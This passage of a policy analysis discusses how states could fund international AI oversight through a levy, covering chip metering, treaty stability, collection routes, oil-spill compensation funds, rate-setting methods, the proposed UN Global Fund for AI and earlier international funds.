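Governments could instead measure the computing itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a report series for the British research agency ARIA, discuss adding a second processor to AI chips, inside a tamper-resistant case, to produce records of the chip's activity that other states could verify. They have safety rules in mind, such as limits on training. A levy on computing would need little more than a running count of the computing done, but that count would not measure tokens or revenue.

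Rival states would each suspect a device designed by the other of containing a back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the states could design it together and justify every choice, or fit two processors, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if the two disagree. As an example, they say duplication might raise the device's cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Either figure is far higher than the levy on chip spending needed to raise $3 billion a year, which is under 1%. A levy could use meters that states had installed for safety reasons, but it couldn't justify installing them.

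The meters would not need to be perfect for tax purposes. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors examine about one finished device in every thousand. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 rigged devices, the chance of inspectors examining at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. For 3,000 devices it would be 95%, and for ten only 1%. Ten rigged devices could be a disaster for a safety agreement, since one may be enough to extract a powerful model from the protected system, but a tax office would lose only the levy on those ten.

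The meters would need to be accompanied by a registry of chips and data centres, because companies could otherwise buy chips without meters. A government might also claim that some of its chips had been lost. To address this, Aarne and Petrie propose operating licences that other states could refuse to renew for missing chips.

Aarne and Petrie also ask which kind of agreement would better survive a sudden defection. Under a verification-based agreement, chips only report what they have done, and states that see a violation retaliate by other means. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and changing the rules takes the signatures of all or most members. Aarne and Petrie think the verification-based kind is probably more stable, although the ruleset-based kind looks safer because no government can simply walk out.

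Their model has two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If it collapses, the blocs race, and winning is worth U while losing is worth 0. The race ends in catastrophe, also worth 0, with probability d. If the bloc that defects first has probability p of winning, cooperation holds as long as

U × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With U at 1.5 and d at 10%, cooperating is worth more than defecting only if p, the defector's chance of winning, stays below 0.74. If chips only report, and the other bloc sees the violation and responds quickly, p might be 0.6, which makes defecting worth 0.81, less than cooperating. Under a ruleset, a bloc that had secretly learned to disable the restrictions could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. If that raised p to 0.8, defecting would be worth 1.08, more than cooperating.

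The comparison reverses if a few hours of rule-breaking could bring a decisive advantage, because retaliation would then come too late. Aarne and Petrie don't think this is plausible at present. They also admit that treating defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe makes defection look less tempting than it may be.

A state that stops collecting a levy gains money rather than a head start in AI, so the others can wait until the next payment date to find out. The levy could be enforced with chips that stop working when their owner hasn't paid. Collection would be very reliable, but whoever issued the chips' licences could shut down another country's data centres, which is a lot to concede for a 3% charge. Annual reports and outside checks are probably enough to detect non-payment, but they don't prevent free-riding. In the earlier example of 20 states, 19 would keep paying even if they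 could see that the last one wasn't.

### Three routes for the money

If states pool the proceeds, the simplest legal route is for each state to collect the levy and pass it on, as some do with charges on airline tickets. Every state already has a tax office and courts. But the money then sits in a national treasury, where a finance minister can delay it or a parliament can refuse to release it. Other members therefore have to trust each government to pass the money on, as well as trusting its companies to pay what they owe.

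If companies pay an international fund directly, national treasuries never hold the money, and the fund's own accounts show which companies have paid. The fund needs the right to sue companies that don't pay in national courts, so each member has to recognise that right in domestic law.

An intermediary that handles customers' payments could also withhold the levy. On a $20 subscription with a 3% levy, an app store or card company would send 60 cents to the tax office and $19.40 to the developer, minus its own fees. This suits market states, because the intermediary often operates locally even when the developer doesn't. It works less well when a large customer pays the developer by bank transfer, or when the AI is one feature in a bundle and the card company can't tell what share of the price to tax.

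### The oil pollution funds

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) are the best precedent for direct payment. They compensate people for tanker spills in member states when the shipowner's insurance doesn't cover the damage, and have paid out £823 million since 1978, according to their *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The main fund, the 1992 Fund, had 121 members liable to report for 2024.

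Under the *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation* (1992), anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year owes a contribution. Oil counts each time it arrives at a port, even from another port in the same country, according to the IOPC Funds guide to contributions (2025). Oil landed in a non-member state and carried overland into a member state also counts, which closes an obvious loophole.

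Each year the members decide how much the Fund needs and divide it by the tonnes of oil received. The 2025 levy for the general account was £8 million on 1.445 billion tonnes, or about half a penny per tonne, so a refinery that received 10 million tonnes owed £55,355. Crossing the threshold cost a company about £830, too little to make it reorganise to avoid the levy. Large spills have separate accounts, and contributors get back what remains. After the tanker *Erika* sank in 1999, contributors paid £118 million and later recovered £51.2 million.

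Member states don't normally pay, but they have to report the name, address and tonnage of each contributor every year. The Fund's director then invoices the companies, and each state must make sure they pay, using penalties under its own law if necessary. A state can also volunteer to take on the debt. The Fund sends monthly reminders to states whose reports are late and since 2025 has systematically compared states' figures with commercial trade data, according to IOPC Funds' *Submission of Oil Reports* (2025). By October 2025, the reports for 2024 covered an estimated 97% of the expected oil. Companies had paid 99.58% of all contributions ever levied, according to the record of the November 2025 meetings by IOPC Funds (2025).

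Reporting is the weak point, because a government can shield its companies from an invoice by sending no report. IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026) lists 30 members with gaps in their reporting at the end of 2025. The Dominican Republic had sent no reports in 26 years of membership, and Syria none in 16. If a state is two or more reports behind, the Fund assesses compensation claims from its public authorities but doesn't pay them until the state catches up. Private victims such as fishers are still paid. IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026) lists 15 states under that measure in February 2026 and 36 barred from certain posts. Neither penalty puts pressure on a government that has had no spill and doesn't want one of those posts.

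The members have therefore made the rules stricter. In 2023 they let the director bill companies on estimated tonnages, and he did so in March 2025. That year Panama and Senegal each filed six years of overdue reports. IOPC Funds' *Measures Encouraging the Submission of Oil Reports* (2025) identified another gap. The treaty made states liable for losses caused by their missing reports, but the penalties didn't cover those losses. The members extended the penalties to cover them in November 2025, over one delegation's objection that the treaties don't allow the Fund to defer payment of valid claims.

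Collection is harder when sanctions prevent a company from paying. Iran told the same meetings that sanctions had blocked its attempts to settle overdue contributions, and the Fund has stopped charging interest on them. An AI fund could have the same trouble collecting from a Chinese developer under American sanctions.

A separate Supplementary Fund offers higher compensation to states that join it. It treats each member as having received at least a million tonnes of oil, and that member's government pays for any shortfall. When the fund first collected money, in 2006, Japan had received almost 32% of the oil, but a temporary rule capped its share at 20% and contributors in other countries paid the difference.

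The near-perfect payment record was achieved with a very small levy. The 1992 Fund asked for a total of £34.5 million by March 2026. Guinea is seven years behind on its reports, but based on its last reported tonnage it would owe the general account less than £1,000. A $3 billion AI levy would be more than 50 times larger than the 1992 Fund's, and would fall on far fewer companies if only frontier developers paid.

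The Fund also operates without the largest economies. The United States is not a member, and the treaty covers China only for Hong Kong. India receives 17% of the oil that counts, and Japan and South Korea about 10% each. The arrangement works because the payers are buyers inside member states, so nobody has to audit a foreign oil producer or shipowner. Under an AI levy on the same pattern, banks, telecoms companies and other large buyers of AI services in the coalition would pay, and local tax offices can already inspect their accounts. The levy would miss households, and it would tax the business inputs that Irwin and colleagues want to exempt.

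## Agreeing on a rate: one common rate, national pledges or assessed shares

The members of the oil pollution fund agree on a total each year and divide it according to tonnes of oil. States that wanted an AI levy would start without such a rule. They could adopt one rate for everybody, let each government pledge its own, or divide a total by a formula, as the United Nations does with its budget. The method matters because it changes what a government gets in return for offering more.

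### One rate for everybody

The economist Martin Weitzman argued for a single rate in climate policy. His paper *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (2013) models countries that must all charge the same price for carbon emissions. A country that asks for a higher price bears a higher cost, but it also makes every other country cut its emissions further. In a summary of the argument, *Internalizing the Climate Externality*, he calls this a "countervailing force" against free-riding. A country that negotiates its own emissions cap has no such incentive, so it asks for the largest cap it can get.

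Suppose ten identical states can each charge a levy. A rate of t raises t units in a state and costs that state t²/2, counting everything it gives up, so each increase costs more than the last. Every unit raised anywhere is worth 0.2 to each of the ten states. A state that sets its own rate gains 0.2 from each extra unit it raises, at a marginal cost of t, so it stops at t = 0.2. Under a common rate, the other nine states each raise an extra unit whenever this state does, so it gains 10 × 0.2 = 2 at the same marginal cost and wants a rate of 2.

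| | Rate | Raised by all ten | Each state gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state chooses alone | 0.2 | 2 | 0.38 |
| One common rate | 2 | 20 | 2 |

The states are equally selfish in the first and second rows. A rate of 2 is also best for the ten together, so they have nothing to bargain over.

*Global Carbon Pricing* (Cramton, MacKay and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a game that needs no vote. Ten players have $10 each. A referee doubles whatever they put in a pot and divides it equally among them, so a player gets back 20 cents from each dollar he puts in. If each player must pay exactly what he pledges, a selfish player pledges nothing. In a second version, which Cramton and colleagues call "I will if you will", nobody has to pay more than the lowest pledge. A player who pledges $10 risks nothing, because he pays it only if everyone does, and in that case he ends up with $20.

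Both examples leave out each state's decision whether to join. If one of the ten states refuses, the other nine want a rate of 1.8, and the holdout, charging 0.2, gains 3.26 instead of 2. Under the stability test for treaties, only three states in this example form an agreement, with a rate of 0.6, and all ten states together raise 3.2 units instead of 20. A common rate makes the members more ambitious, which makes staying outside more attractive. Weitzman avoids the problem by assuming that the price is binding.

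Real states also want different rates, so somebody has to choose among them. Weitzman imagines a world assembly in which countries vote in proportion to their population and the majority sets the price. In his model, that price is close to the best one for the world if the median person benefits about as much as the average person. The United States, with about 4% of the world's people, would surely refuse to let such an assembly set a charge on its companies. Weitzman's more practical argument is that one price is easier to agree on than a separate cap for each country, especially if governments see equal effort as fair. He would also let each country keep its revenue, so a high rate would not oblige anyone to send money abroad.

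### Pledges

Governments often prefer to choose their own figures. The usual method in climate talks has been "pledge and review", under which each country announces what it will do and the others review its progress. According to Cramton and colleagues, Japan invented it in 1991 for the UN climate convention. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the commitments of European Union countries ranged from a 30% cut in emissions to a 40% increase. Before the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries could pledge almost anything. Even if they all kept their pledges, they would emit about 815 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030. The budget for keeping warming below 2°C was between 630 and 1,180 billion tonnes for the whole century.

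Christiana Figueres, who led the UN climate secretariat, said that governments were making these pledges "for the benefit of their own economy". In the ten-state example, each state would then pledge 0.2. A review can't improve on this, because 0.2 is each state's best choice whatever the others charge.

Some governments offer more than self-interest requires, but they tend to give up when others don't follow. Cramton and colleagues expect climate pledges to decline as contributions do in laboratory games, where players contribute something in the first round, see that others have held back, and contribute less in each later round. In some experiments one player's early commitment encourages the rest, but the effect is usually small, particularly when the players differ. Governments also care about their reputations in a way that anonymous players don't, so pledges may hold up better than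 these games suggest. Pledges have the clear advantage of attracting wide participation. Every country signed the Paris Agreement, partly because it required so little of any of them.

A pledge can also depend on what other states do. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* finds that, in theory, pledges to match other countries' efforts can increase countries' efforts and welfare without much international monitoring or enforcement. If each of the ten states promised to match every unit that any other state raised, one state's extra unit would raise ten in total, and all of them would again want a rate of 2. For an AI levy, a parliament could write the promise into its tax law, so that the national rate rose automatically as other countries raised theirs. Other states would have to believe the promise, though, and a parliament can repeal its own law.

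### Shares of a total

States that want to fund something with a known cost, such as an inspectorate, could set the budget first and then divide it among themselves. The UN regular budget, $3.45 billion in 2026, works this way. Every three years, the General Assembly adopts a scale that sets each member's share, which is meant to reflect its capacity to pay.

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets out the formula for members' shares of the budget from 2025 to 2027. It starts from each country's gross national income, averaged over three and six years and normally converted at market exchange rates, and then adjusts for debt. If a country's income per person is below the world average, the formula then reduces the income it counts by 80% of the percentage gap. For example, a country with half the average income per person has a gap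 of 50%, so the formula counts only 60% of its income. No member pays less than 0.001% of the budget or more than 22%, and no least developed country pays more than 0.01%.

Only the United States is at the 22% ceiling, and the other members cover the excess it would otherwise owe under the formula. The Japan Times (2024) reported that China's share rose by 4.75 points to 20.004%, its first time above 20%, while Japan's fell by about a point. The table applies the same scale to the $3 billion a year that an AI coalition might want to raise.

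| State | Share of the UN budget | Share of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.000% | $660 million |
| China | 20.004% | $600 million |
| Japan | 6.930% | $208 million |
| Germany | 5.692% | $171 million |
| United Kingdom | 3.991% | $120 million |
| France | 3.858% | $116 million |
| India | 1.106% | $33 million |
| Kenya | 0.037% | $1.1 million |
| Bangladesh | 0.010% | $0.3 million |

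A charge on developers in their home states would take nearly all the money from American and Chinese companies. Under the UN scale the two countries would pay 42% of the total, so home states should like that scale better than market states do. With shares assessed this way, nobody would have to define AI or count tokens, and each government could raise its share however it liked. But a country's share would not depend on how much risk its companies create, so the charge would pay for oversight without discouraging risky development.

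Fixed shares create some of the same incentive as a common rate, because a state that votes for a bigger budget commits the others to paying more too. The incentive is weaker for states with larger shares. The United States pays 22 cents of every extra dollar, so it should want a bigger budget only if a dollar spent on oversight is worth at least 22 cents to it. A state at the floor pays one dollar of every $100,000, so it can favour almost any budget. When members negotiate the shares themselves, one state's gain is the others' loss.

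UN members must pay their assessments, but no one can force them to. The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025 and by February 2026 owed the regular budget $2.196 billion, about 95% of the total owed by all members, according to AP's *UN is waiting to see how much the US intends to pay* (2026). In September it paid $725 million, according to Press Trust of India's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). At the end of that month it still owed the UN $4.26 billion, including $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Part of the peacekeeping debt builds up automatically because the UN charges the United States 26.15% of peacekeeping costs, while Congress has capped US payments at 25% since 1994.

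The main penalty for a country two years behind is losing its vote in the General Assembly. Venezuela lost its vote when it owed $38 million to the regular budget. A large country can owe far more and keep its vote by paying just enough to stay under the two-year limit.

Until this year, a UN budget rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent money to all members, including those in arrears, even if it had never received the money. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reported that the Assembly had changed the rule for a four-year trial. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the old rule would have cost the regular budget $420 million in January 2027, and that the only real fix was for every member to pay in full.

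An AI inspectorate would probably look more like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which also depends on assessed contributions. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget, largely because the United States hadn't paid its full share, and it had used up its reserve. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported that it would pause operations in December and might have to suspend its work destroying banned munitions in Syria. The United States had paid 20% of its €17 million contribution by October. That sum is trivial for the American government, so cost alone can't explain the delay. The oil pollution funds have collected almost everything they asked for, but they bill companies directly and the United States isn't a member. Income-based shares would make an AI inspectorate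 depend on the United States, the government most likely to withhold money from it.

### Testing the methods on people

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) reports an experiment that compared a common rule with individual commitments and with shares tailored to each player. It was run in Munich with 500 participants in groups of four. In the main version, players had different amounts of money, from 80 to 200 units, and each got back between 0.4 and 0.8 of every unit that anyone put into a common project. Nobody gained by contributing alone, but the group did best if it contributed 300 units in total.

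Players first chose whether to join the negotiation. Those who joined had three minutes to exchange proposals, and then everyone decided what to contribute. Under individual commitments, each player named his own contribution. Under the tailored version, the players had to agree unanimously on a contribution for each of them. Under the uniform version, each player proposed a minimum for all, and the lowest proposal applied to everyone who had joined. In some sessions the players had to keep their commitments, and in others they could break them at no cost. They played five rounds, each with new partners.

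The table gives contributions as a percentage of the best total for the group.

| | Uniform minimum | Individual commitments | Tailored list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players differ, commitments binding | 83 | 45 | 48 |
| Players differ, commitments not binding | 52 | 34 | 34 |
| Players identical, commitments binding | 57 | 41 | 58 |

The uniform minimum did better without enforcement than the other two did with it. This was because raising the lowest proposal raised everybody's contribution, so players who joined proposed high figures. When all four joined, they committed to 96% of the best total. The tailored list failed because players agreed on one only 43% of the time, though when they did agree, they committed to 87% of the best total.

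Identical players could easily see that an equal split was fair, so the tailored list worked as well as the uniform rule. The uniform rule did much worse than it had with unequal players, mainly because only 63% of the players joined, compared with 82%. Schmidt and Ockenfels had predicted that a more effective negotiation would tempt players to stay out. This temptation had little effect in the main version but a clear effect in this one.

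This is strong evidence for a simple rule when players differ in wealth and in how much they benefit. But these players hardly disagreed about the rate. If each could have imposed a minimum on all four, two would have chosen 85 units and two 75. Their preferences diverged sharply only in small groups. A player who gets back 0.4 per unit receives 1.6 when four people each contribute one more unit, but only 0.8 when two do, which is less than he put in. In a pair he should therefore propose zero, and because the lowest proposal applies to both players, his partner is held to zero too. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn of the same danger among 192 countries, some of which will always be unwilling.

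### When a home state wants zero

In the example of ten states, suppose two are home states that see no benefit in the levy, perhaps because they regard international oversight as a threat, while the other eight still value each unit at 0.2. If the lowest proposal binds everyone, the rate is zero. If each state has one vote, the eight choose a rate of 2, although the best rate for the ten together is now 1.6. The home states would then lose 2 each and presumably leave.

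A home state that wants oversight may still object to the rate, because its companies and investors bear more of the cost. If the same levy costs it four times as much, it prefers a rate of 0.5. That rate would give the other states a gain of 0.875 each, which is more than the 0.38 they get by acting alone but less than half of what they would gain at a rate of 2. A low common rate might be worth having as a minimum, with each state free to charge more.

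The other eight states could also leave out the two home states. They would then settle on a rate of 1.6 and gain 1.28 each, so the common rate would keep its advantage among them. This works only if they charge for their own customers' use of AI. An exemption is also hard to confine to two countries. If the rate stayed at 1.6, a third state that got one would save 1.28 in costs and lose only 0.32 in benefits, and so would every state after it.

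A threshold is easier to present as a rule for everyone. Suppose the levy is 3% of a developer's revenue above $10 billion a year. A company with $12 billion owes $60 million, or 0.5% of its revenue, while one with $60 billion owes $1.5 billion, or 2.5%. The effective rate therefore varies between companies even though the states have agreed on a single rate. A threshold high enough to exempt Mistral would probably exempt some Chinese developers too, leaving the American ones to pay nearly everything. States would have to negotiate the threshold as well as the rate, and on the threshold their interests would simply be opposed. A schedule of several rates, such as the two price tiers that governments drafted for shipping emissions, would raise the same problem.

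Rebates look more promising, since every state could charge the same rate and the reluctant ones could get money back. The payment to the two home states has to grow with the rate, because a fixed payment would get them to join but they would still want a rate of zero. If each home state received 1.6 for every unit of the rate, it would want a rate of 1.6. Each of the other eight would pay 0.4 per unit, which would lower the rate they want from 2 to 1.6. All ten would then agree on 1.6 and gain 1.28 each.

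The other eight, however, would gain exactly as much by going ahead without the home states, because the rebate that restores agreement on the rate gives the home states the whole benefit of their joining. A smaller rebate would leave some of that benefit for the eight, but the home states would again want a lower rate than their partners.

Rebates in climate proposals go mostly to poor countries. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft, in *Statement on a Global Carbon-Price Commitment*, would reward poor countries with low emissions while keeping the price the same for everyone. An AI rebate would instead go to the United States and China, the two largest economies, and would come partly from countries like Kenya. Voters in market states might accept this if the home states' companies paid the levy, but hardly if they also paid more for their own subscriptions.

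The same statement would let each country choose its own mix of fuel taxes and tradable permits. That flexibility works for carbon because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, so governments can compare prices per tonne. AI has no such unit, so if one state taxed data centres' electricity and another taxed chatbot subscriptions, nobody could tell whether they were charging the same rate. States that wanted a common rate would first have to agree on a common base.

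Starting with a smaller group would reduce these difficulties. Schmidt and Ockenfels, following the economist William Nordhaus, suggest that a few main players, such as the United States, Europe, China and Japan, might agree on a carbon price first and then use border taxes and aid to bring in other countries. An AI group with the same members would include the two states most likely to propose a rate of zero. A group of market states could more easily agree to charge one rate on their own customers' spending, but each member would be tempted to charge less, and the home states would be free to press it to do so.

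## Who gets the money: the planned UN fund and earlier international funds

A state deciding whether to join a levy will ask where the money goes. A market state that would never pay for safety research in California might pay for computing time in its own region. The closest thing to a common fund for AI is the Global Fund for AI that Guterres has asked the UN to create. It would spend only on AI access for poorer countries, and contributions would be voluntary.

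### The Global Fund for AI

The High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group Guterres convened, recommended the fund in September 2024. It found that no existing fund had the size or mandate to "put a floor under the AI divide". That month UN members also adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology. In paragraph 63, they asked Guterres how to pay for AI skills and infrastructure in poorer countries, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

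Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" up to those that build their own large models. Countries in the lowest tier often lack steady electricity and internet connections, and private investors rarely lend to them. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy. The fund would give each country in the lowest tier a minimum of trained people, computing power, data and reusable models. Guterres estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion would move a first group of countries up a tier in two to four years, and suggested that the fund could close once it met its goals.

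In February 2026 Guterres named the top of that range, $3 billion, as his target. He told a summit in New Delhi that this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN Geneva's *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*. A levy that raised $3 billion a year could fill the fund in one year. But each recipient's share would be modest. The UN counts 92 members as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands, and an equal split would give each about $33 million. At roughly $30,000 for an advanced chip, that would buy about a thousand chips, with nothing left for power or staff.

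Guterres said in July 2026 that he was about to send the General Assembly his recommendation. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, told reporters that the fund was part of a wider UN reform and would pass to the session starting in September, and that it was too early to discuss figures (Donmez, 2026). She expected the UN to set up the fund before the next global meeting on AI governance in 2027. In the United Nations transcript *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, she also says that "money is hardly the challenge" in a world of billions and trillions.

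On 23 November Guterres still described the fund as one he had proposed, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find the donors.

A vote two days later suggests how hard that could be. The Assembly's committee on economic matters approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States, Japan, Switzerland and Norway voted against it, and Ireland objected on behalf of the European Union. An access fund would need money from many of these governments. The draft did not create the fund, however, and several opponents objected mainly to procedure. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money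 for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the 2027 meeting.

In-kind help has moved faster. In July 2026 a UN-backed network of AI training centres opened in Geneva with members from 19 countries and organisations, according to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). By November it had 27 centres. A centre at Fudan, in Shanghai, led its temporary secretariat and the drafting of its rules. The network plans to develop courses and widen access to shared computing and data. The network lets China contribute and gain influence without paying into a fund that others control.

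### What "voluntary" rules out

Members had asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options". The word "voluntary" probably made the request acceptable to governments that would have refused a charge. It also reflects the limits of the Assembly's power. The Assembly can bill members for the UN's own budget, but it cannot tax companies, and compulsory payments to a separate fund would need a treaty that each state ratified.

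Guterres could therefore not propose a levy on developers, assessed shares or a penalty for staying out. His closest substitute is a "digital infrastructure transaction contribution", under which a consortium of large technology platforms would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions to the fund. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower rate. The higher rate would bring in only about $350 million if it were applied to the more than $700 billion that large technology companies planned to invest in AI this year.

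Guterres argues that customers and shareholders would hardly notice such small percentages. But a company that handled $1 trillion in transactions would give between $100 million and $500 million a year, while a rival outside the consortium would give nothing.

His report also considers "AI development bonds", modelled on a scheme that has financed vaccines since 2006. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, and the vaccine alliance Gavi gets the money at once. Governments choose whether to pledge, so the mandate does allow some binding commitment. Franczak and Abrar (2026), in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, count more than $10 billion in bonds sold and more than $6 billion passed to Gavi. Some of the donors' money goes on interest, which can be worthwhile for vaccines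 because a child immunised early stays protected. The bonds suit computing equipment less well, because donors would still be paying for the chips long after they became obsolete. Power lines and buildings would be a better use of such bonds.

Another of his options is a debt swap, in which a creditor cancels a debt if the borrower spends an equal amount on AI. A country that was repaying $10 million a year could then spend that money on training programmers. A country that had already stopped repaying would have no money to redirect, and the poorest borrowers are the most likely to have stopped.

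Voluntary funds can raise large sums. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which Guterres offers as a model, relies on voluntary pledges and has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. That is about $2.8 billion a year, nearly the whole AI target. But its largest donor has been the United States, which opposes a UN role in governing AI. Aid budgets are also shrinking. Franczak and Abrar cite OECD projections that aid from the main donor countries may have fallen by 9% to 18% between 2024 and 2025.

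### Four earlier funds

Four international funds are similar enough to a shared levy to be worth comparing with one. Each seeks money from private companies, their customers or governments under rules that several states have agreed on.

Unitaid, a health agency in Geneva, pays for better access to treatments and tests for diseases such as HIV and malaria. Its best-known source of money is a surcharge on airline tickets, which France and Brazil championed in 2006 with early support from Chile. Each government decides whether to adopt the charge. Airlines then add it to every ticket sold in the country, with higher rates in business and first class, and passengers can't decline it. By 2024 France, South Korea, Chile and seven African countries were charging it, and Norway was giving Unitaid part of the revenue from a carbon tax, according to Franczak and Abrar. Their list doesn't include Brazil,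 and its only G20 members are France and South Korea.

According to Guterres's report, the charge had raised more than $2.5 billion by mid-2025, or about $130 million a year. Franczak and Abrar estimate that adoption across the G20 could bring in $1 billion to $3 billion a year. By their figures, France's tax raised about €370 million in 2023, of which €210 million went to Unitaid. The other 43% went elsewhere, even though France leads the scheme. They report that attempts to copy the charge, including one on mining and oil companies, have not succeeded.

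The fund for pandemic influenza grew out of a dispute over virus samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of a deadly bird flu to laboratories linked to the World Health Organization (WHO), because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians would not be able to afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Governments agreed to share viruses, and companies that use WHO's laboratory network to make flu vaccines, drugs or tests agreed to pay half the network's running costs. WHO's members set the companies' contribution at $28 million a year and divided it roughly by sales. Vaccine makers that receive pandemic viruses also promise some of their output to WHO in a pandemic. WHO has collected most of the money each year.

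Drug companies, cosmetics firms, plant breeders and others use genetic data that scientists have taken from wild species, often in poor countries. The Cali Fund, which UN members launched in February 2025 under the biodiversity convention, asks larger companies in these industries to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. At least half the money should support indigenous peoples and local communities. Some estimates put the potential income at $1 billion a year. The first payment, in November 2025, was $1,000 from a small company called TierraViva AI.

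The Multilateral Fund was set up under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India stayed out of the treaty at first because the substitutes would cost them more. In 1990 the richer members offered to pay developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million over three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. Donors share the contributions roughly by the UN scale and have agreed a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, or about $320 million a year. They have paid most of what they owed over the fund's life, though Russia and some other former Soviet states were in arrears for long periods.

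| Fund | Who pays, and on what | Who decides on spending | What has come in | Who free-rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitaid's ticket charge | Passengers, per ticket | A board of governments, charities, patients' groups and WHO | Over $2.5 billion in 19 years | States that never adopted it |
| Influenza framework | Makers of flu products, by sales | WHO's head, advised by member states' experts | Most of $28 million a year | Makers that pay late or not at all |
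| Cali Fund | Companies using genetic data, by profit or revenue | A committee under the biodiversity treaty | $1,000 by November 2025 | Almost every company it asks |
| Multilateral Fund | Richer states, by a scale | Donors and recipients in equal numbers | Most of each budget | A few donors in arrears |

### Something that only payment buys

The Cali Fund's result follows from companies having little reason to pay. They can download the genetic data free from public databases. A company that pays receives a certificate stating that it has shared its benefits fairly, which may please its customers but doesn't help its research. No country has to make its companies pay, and a company that paid 0.1% of its revenue would give up money that its competitors kept.

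Flu vaccine makers are buying something more useful, because WHO's network tells them which strains to target and supplies the viruses. A threat by WHO to cut off a company that didn't pay would still be weak, because in a pandemic WHO would want every manufacturer to have the virus. The small bill is probably as important a reason that companies pay, since the whole industry shares $28 million and no company gains much by arguing.

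The ticket charge works even though it offers payers nothing, because governments compel them to pay. Governments can still free-ride, however, by choosing not to adopt the charge. Adoption has been poor after twenty years, even though Franczak and Abrar quote the French government as having seen no effect on air traffic or tourism.

Donors to the Multilateral Fund got more protection of the ozone layer than they could have bought alone, because their own cuts would have achieved less if China and India had expanded production of the same chemicals. Chemical companies in donor countries could also sell the substitutes. The money was not the only reason to join, since the treaty restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside it.

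The World Intellectual Property Organization has perhaps the simplest arrangement of any international body. Fees provide about 95% of its income, or roughly $500 million a year, according to Franczak and Abrar. Most of the fees come from inventors who file one patent application that all participating countries recognise, and part of the money pays for help to developing countries. An AI fund could sell something similar, such as a safety test that every member accepted. If developers submitted 30 models a year, a fee of $100 million per model would raise $3 billion. The fee would probably far exceed the cost of a test, so developers would see most of it as a tax. They would pay only if members with large markets refused untested models.

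Most of the countries that the Global Fund for AI would help first have no obvious source of bargaining power like Indonesia's virus samples, though some have languages that developers want data on.

### Who votes

Guterres's report would put donors on the fund's steering committee, along with UN bodies and representatives of the recipients. Independent experts would assess projects, and smaller donors and civil society groups would give their views through an advisory group. This arrangement is meant to reassure large donor governments, but it fits badly with what many recipients asked for in New York in September. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", as The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026)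 reported.

The Multilateral Fund's executive committee has seven members from donor countries and seven from recipients. It works by consensus. If members could not agree, a decision would need two-thirds of the votes (ten of fourteen), including a majority of each group (four of seven), so any four donors or any four recipients could block a project.

A levy on developers would make that balance harder to strike. If American companies paid 70% of it and votes were proportional to contributions, the United States would control the fund, and other governments would have little reason to help collect the levy. If each UN member had one vote, the United States would have about 0.5% of the votes. The two-group rule would avoid both outcomes, but someone would have to decide which group China belongs to, since it receives money from the Multilateral Fund as a developing country and is also home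 to frontier AI developers.

Corporate donations pose a separate difficulty. Guterres wants to avoid an "undue preponderance of commercial interests" in the fund, which seems right for a body that would buy a lot of computing. But a technology company might then be asked to donate hundreds of millions of dollars without getting a vote or a product in return, much as the Cali Fund asks of drug companies.

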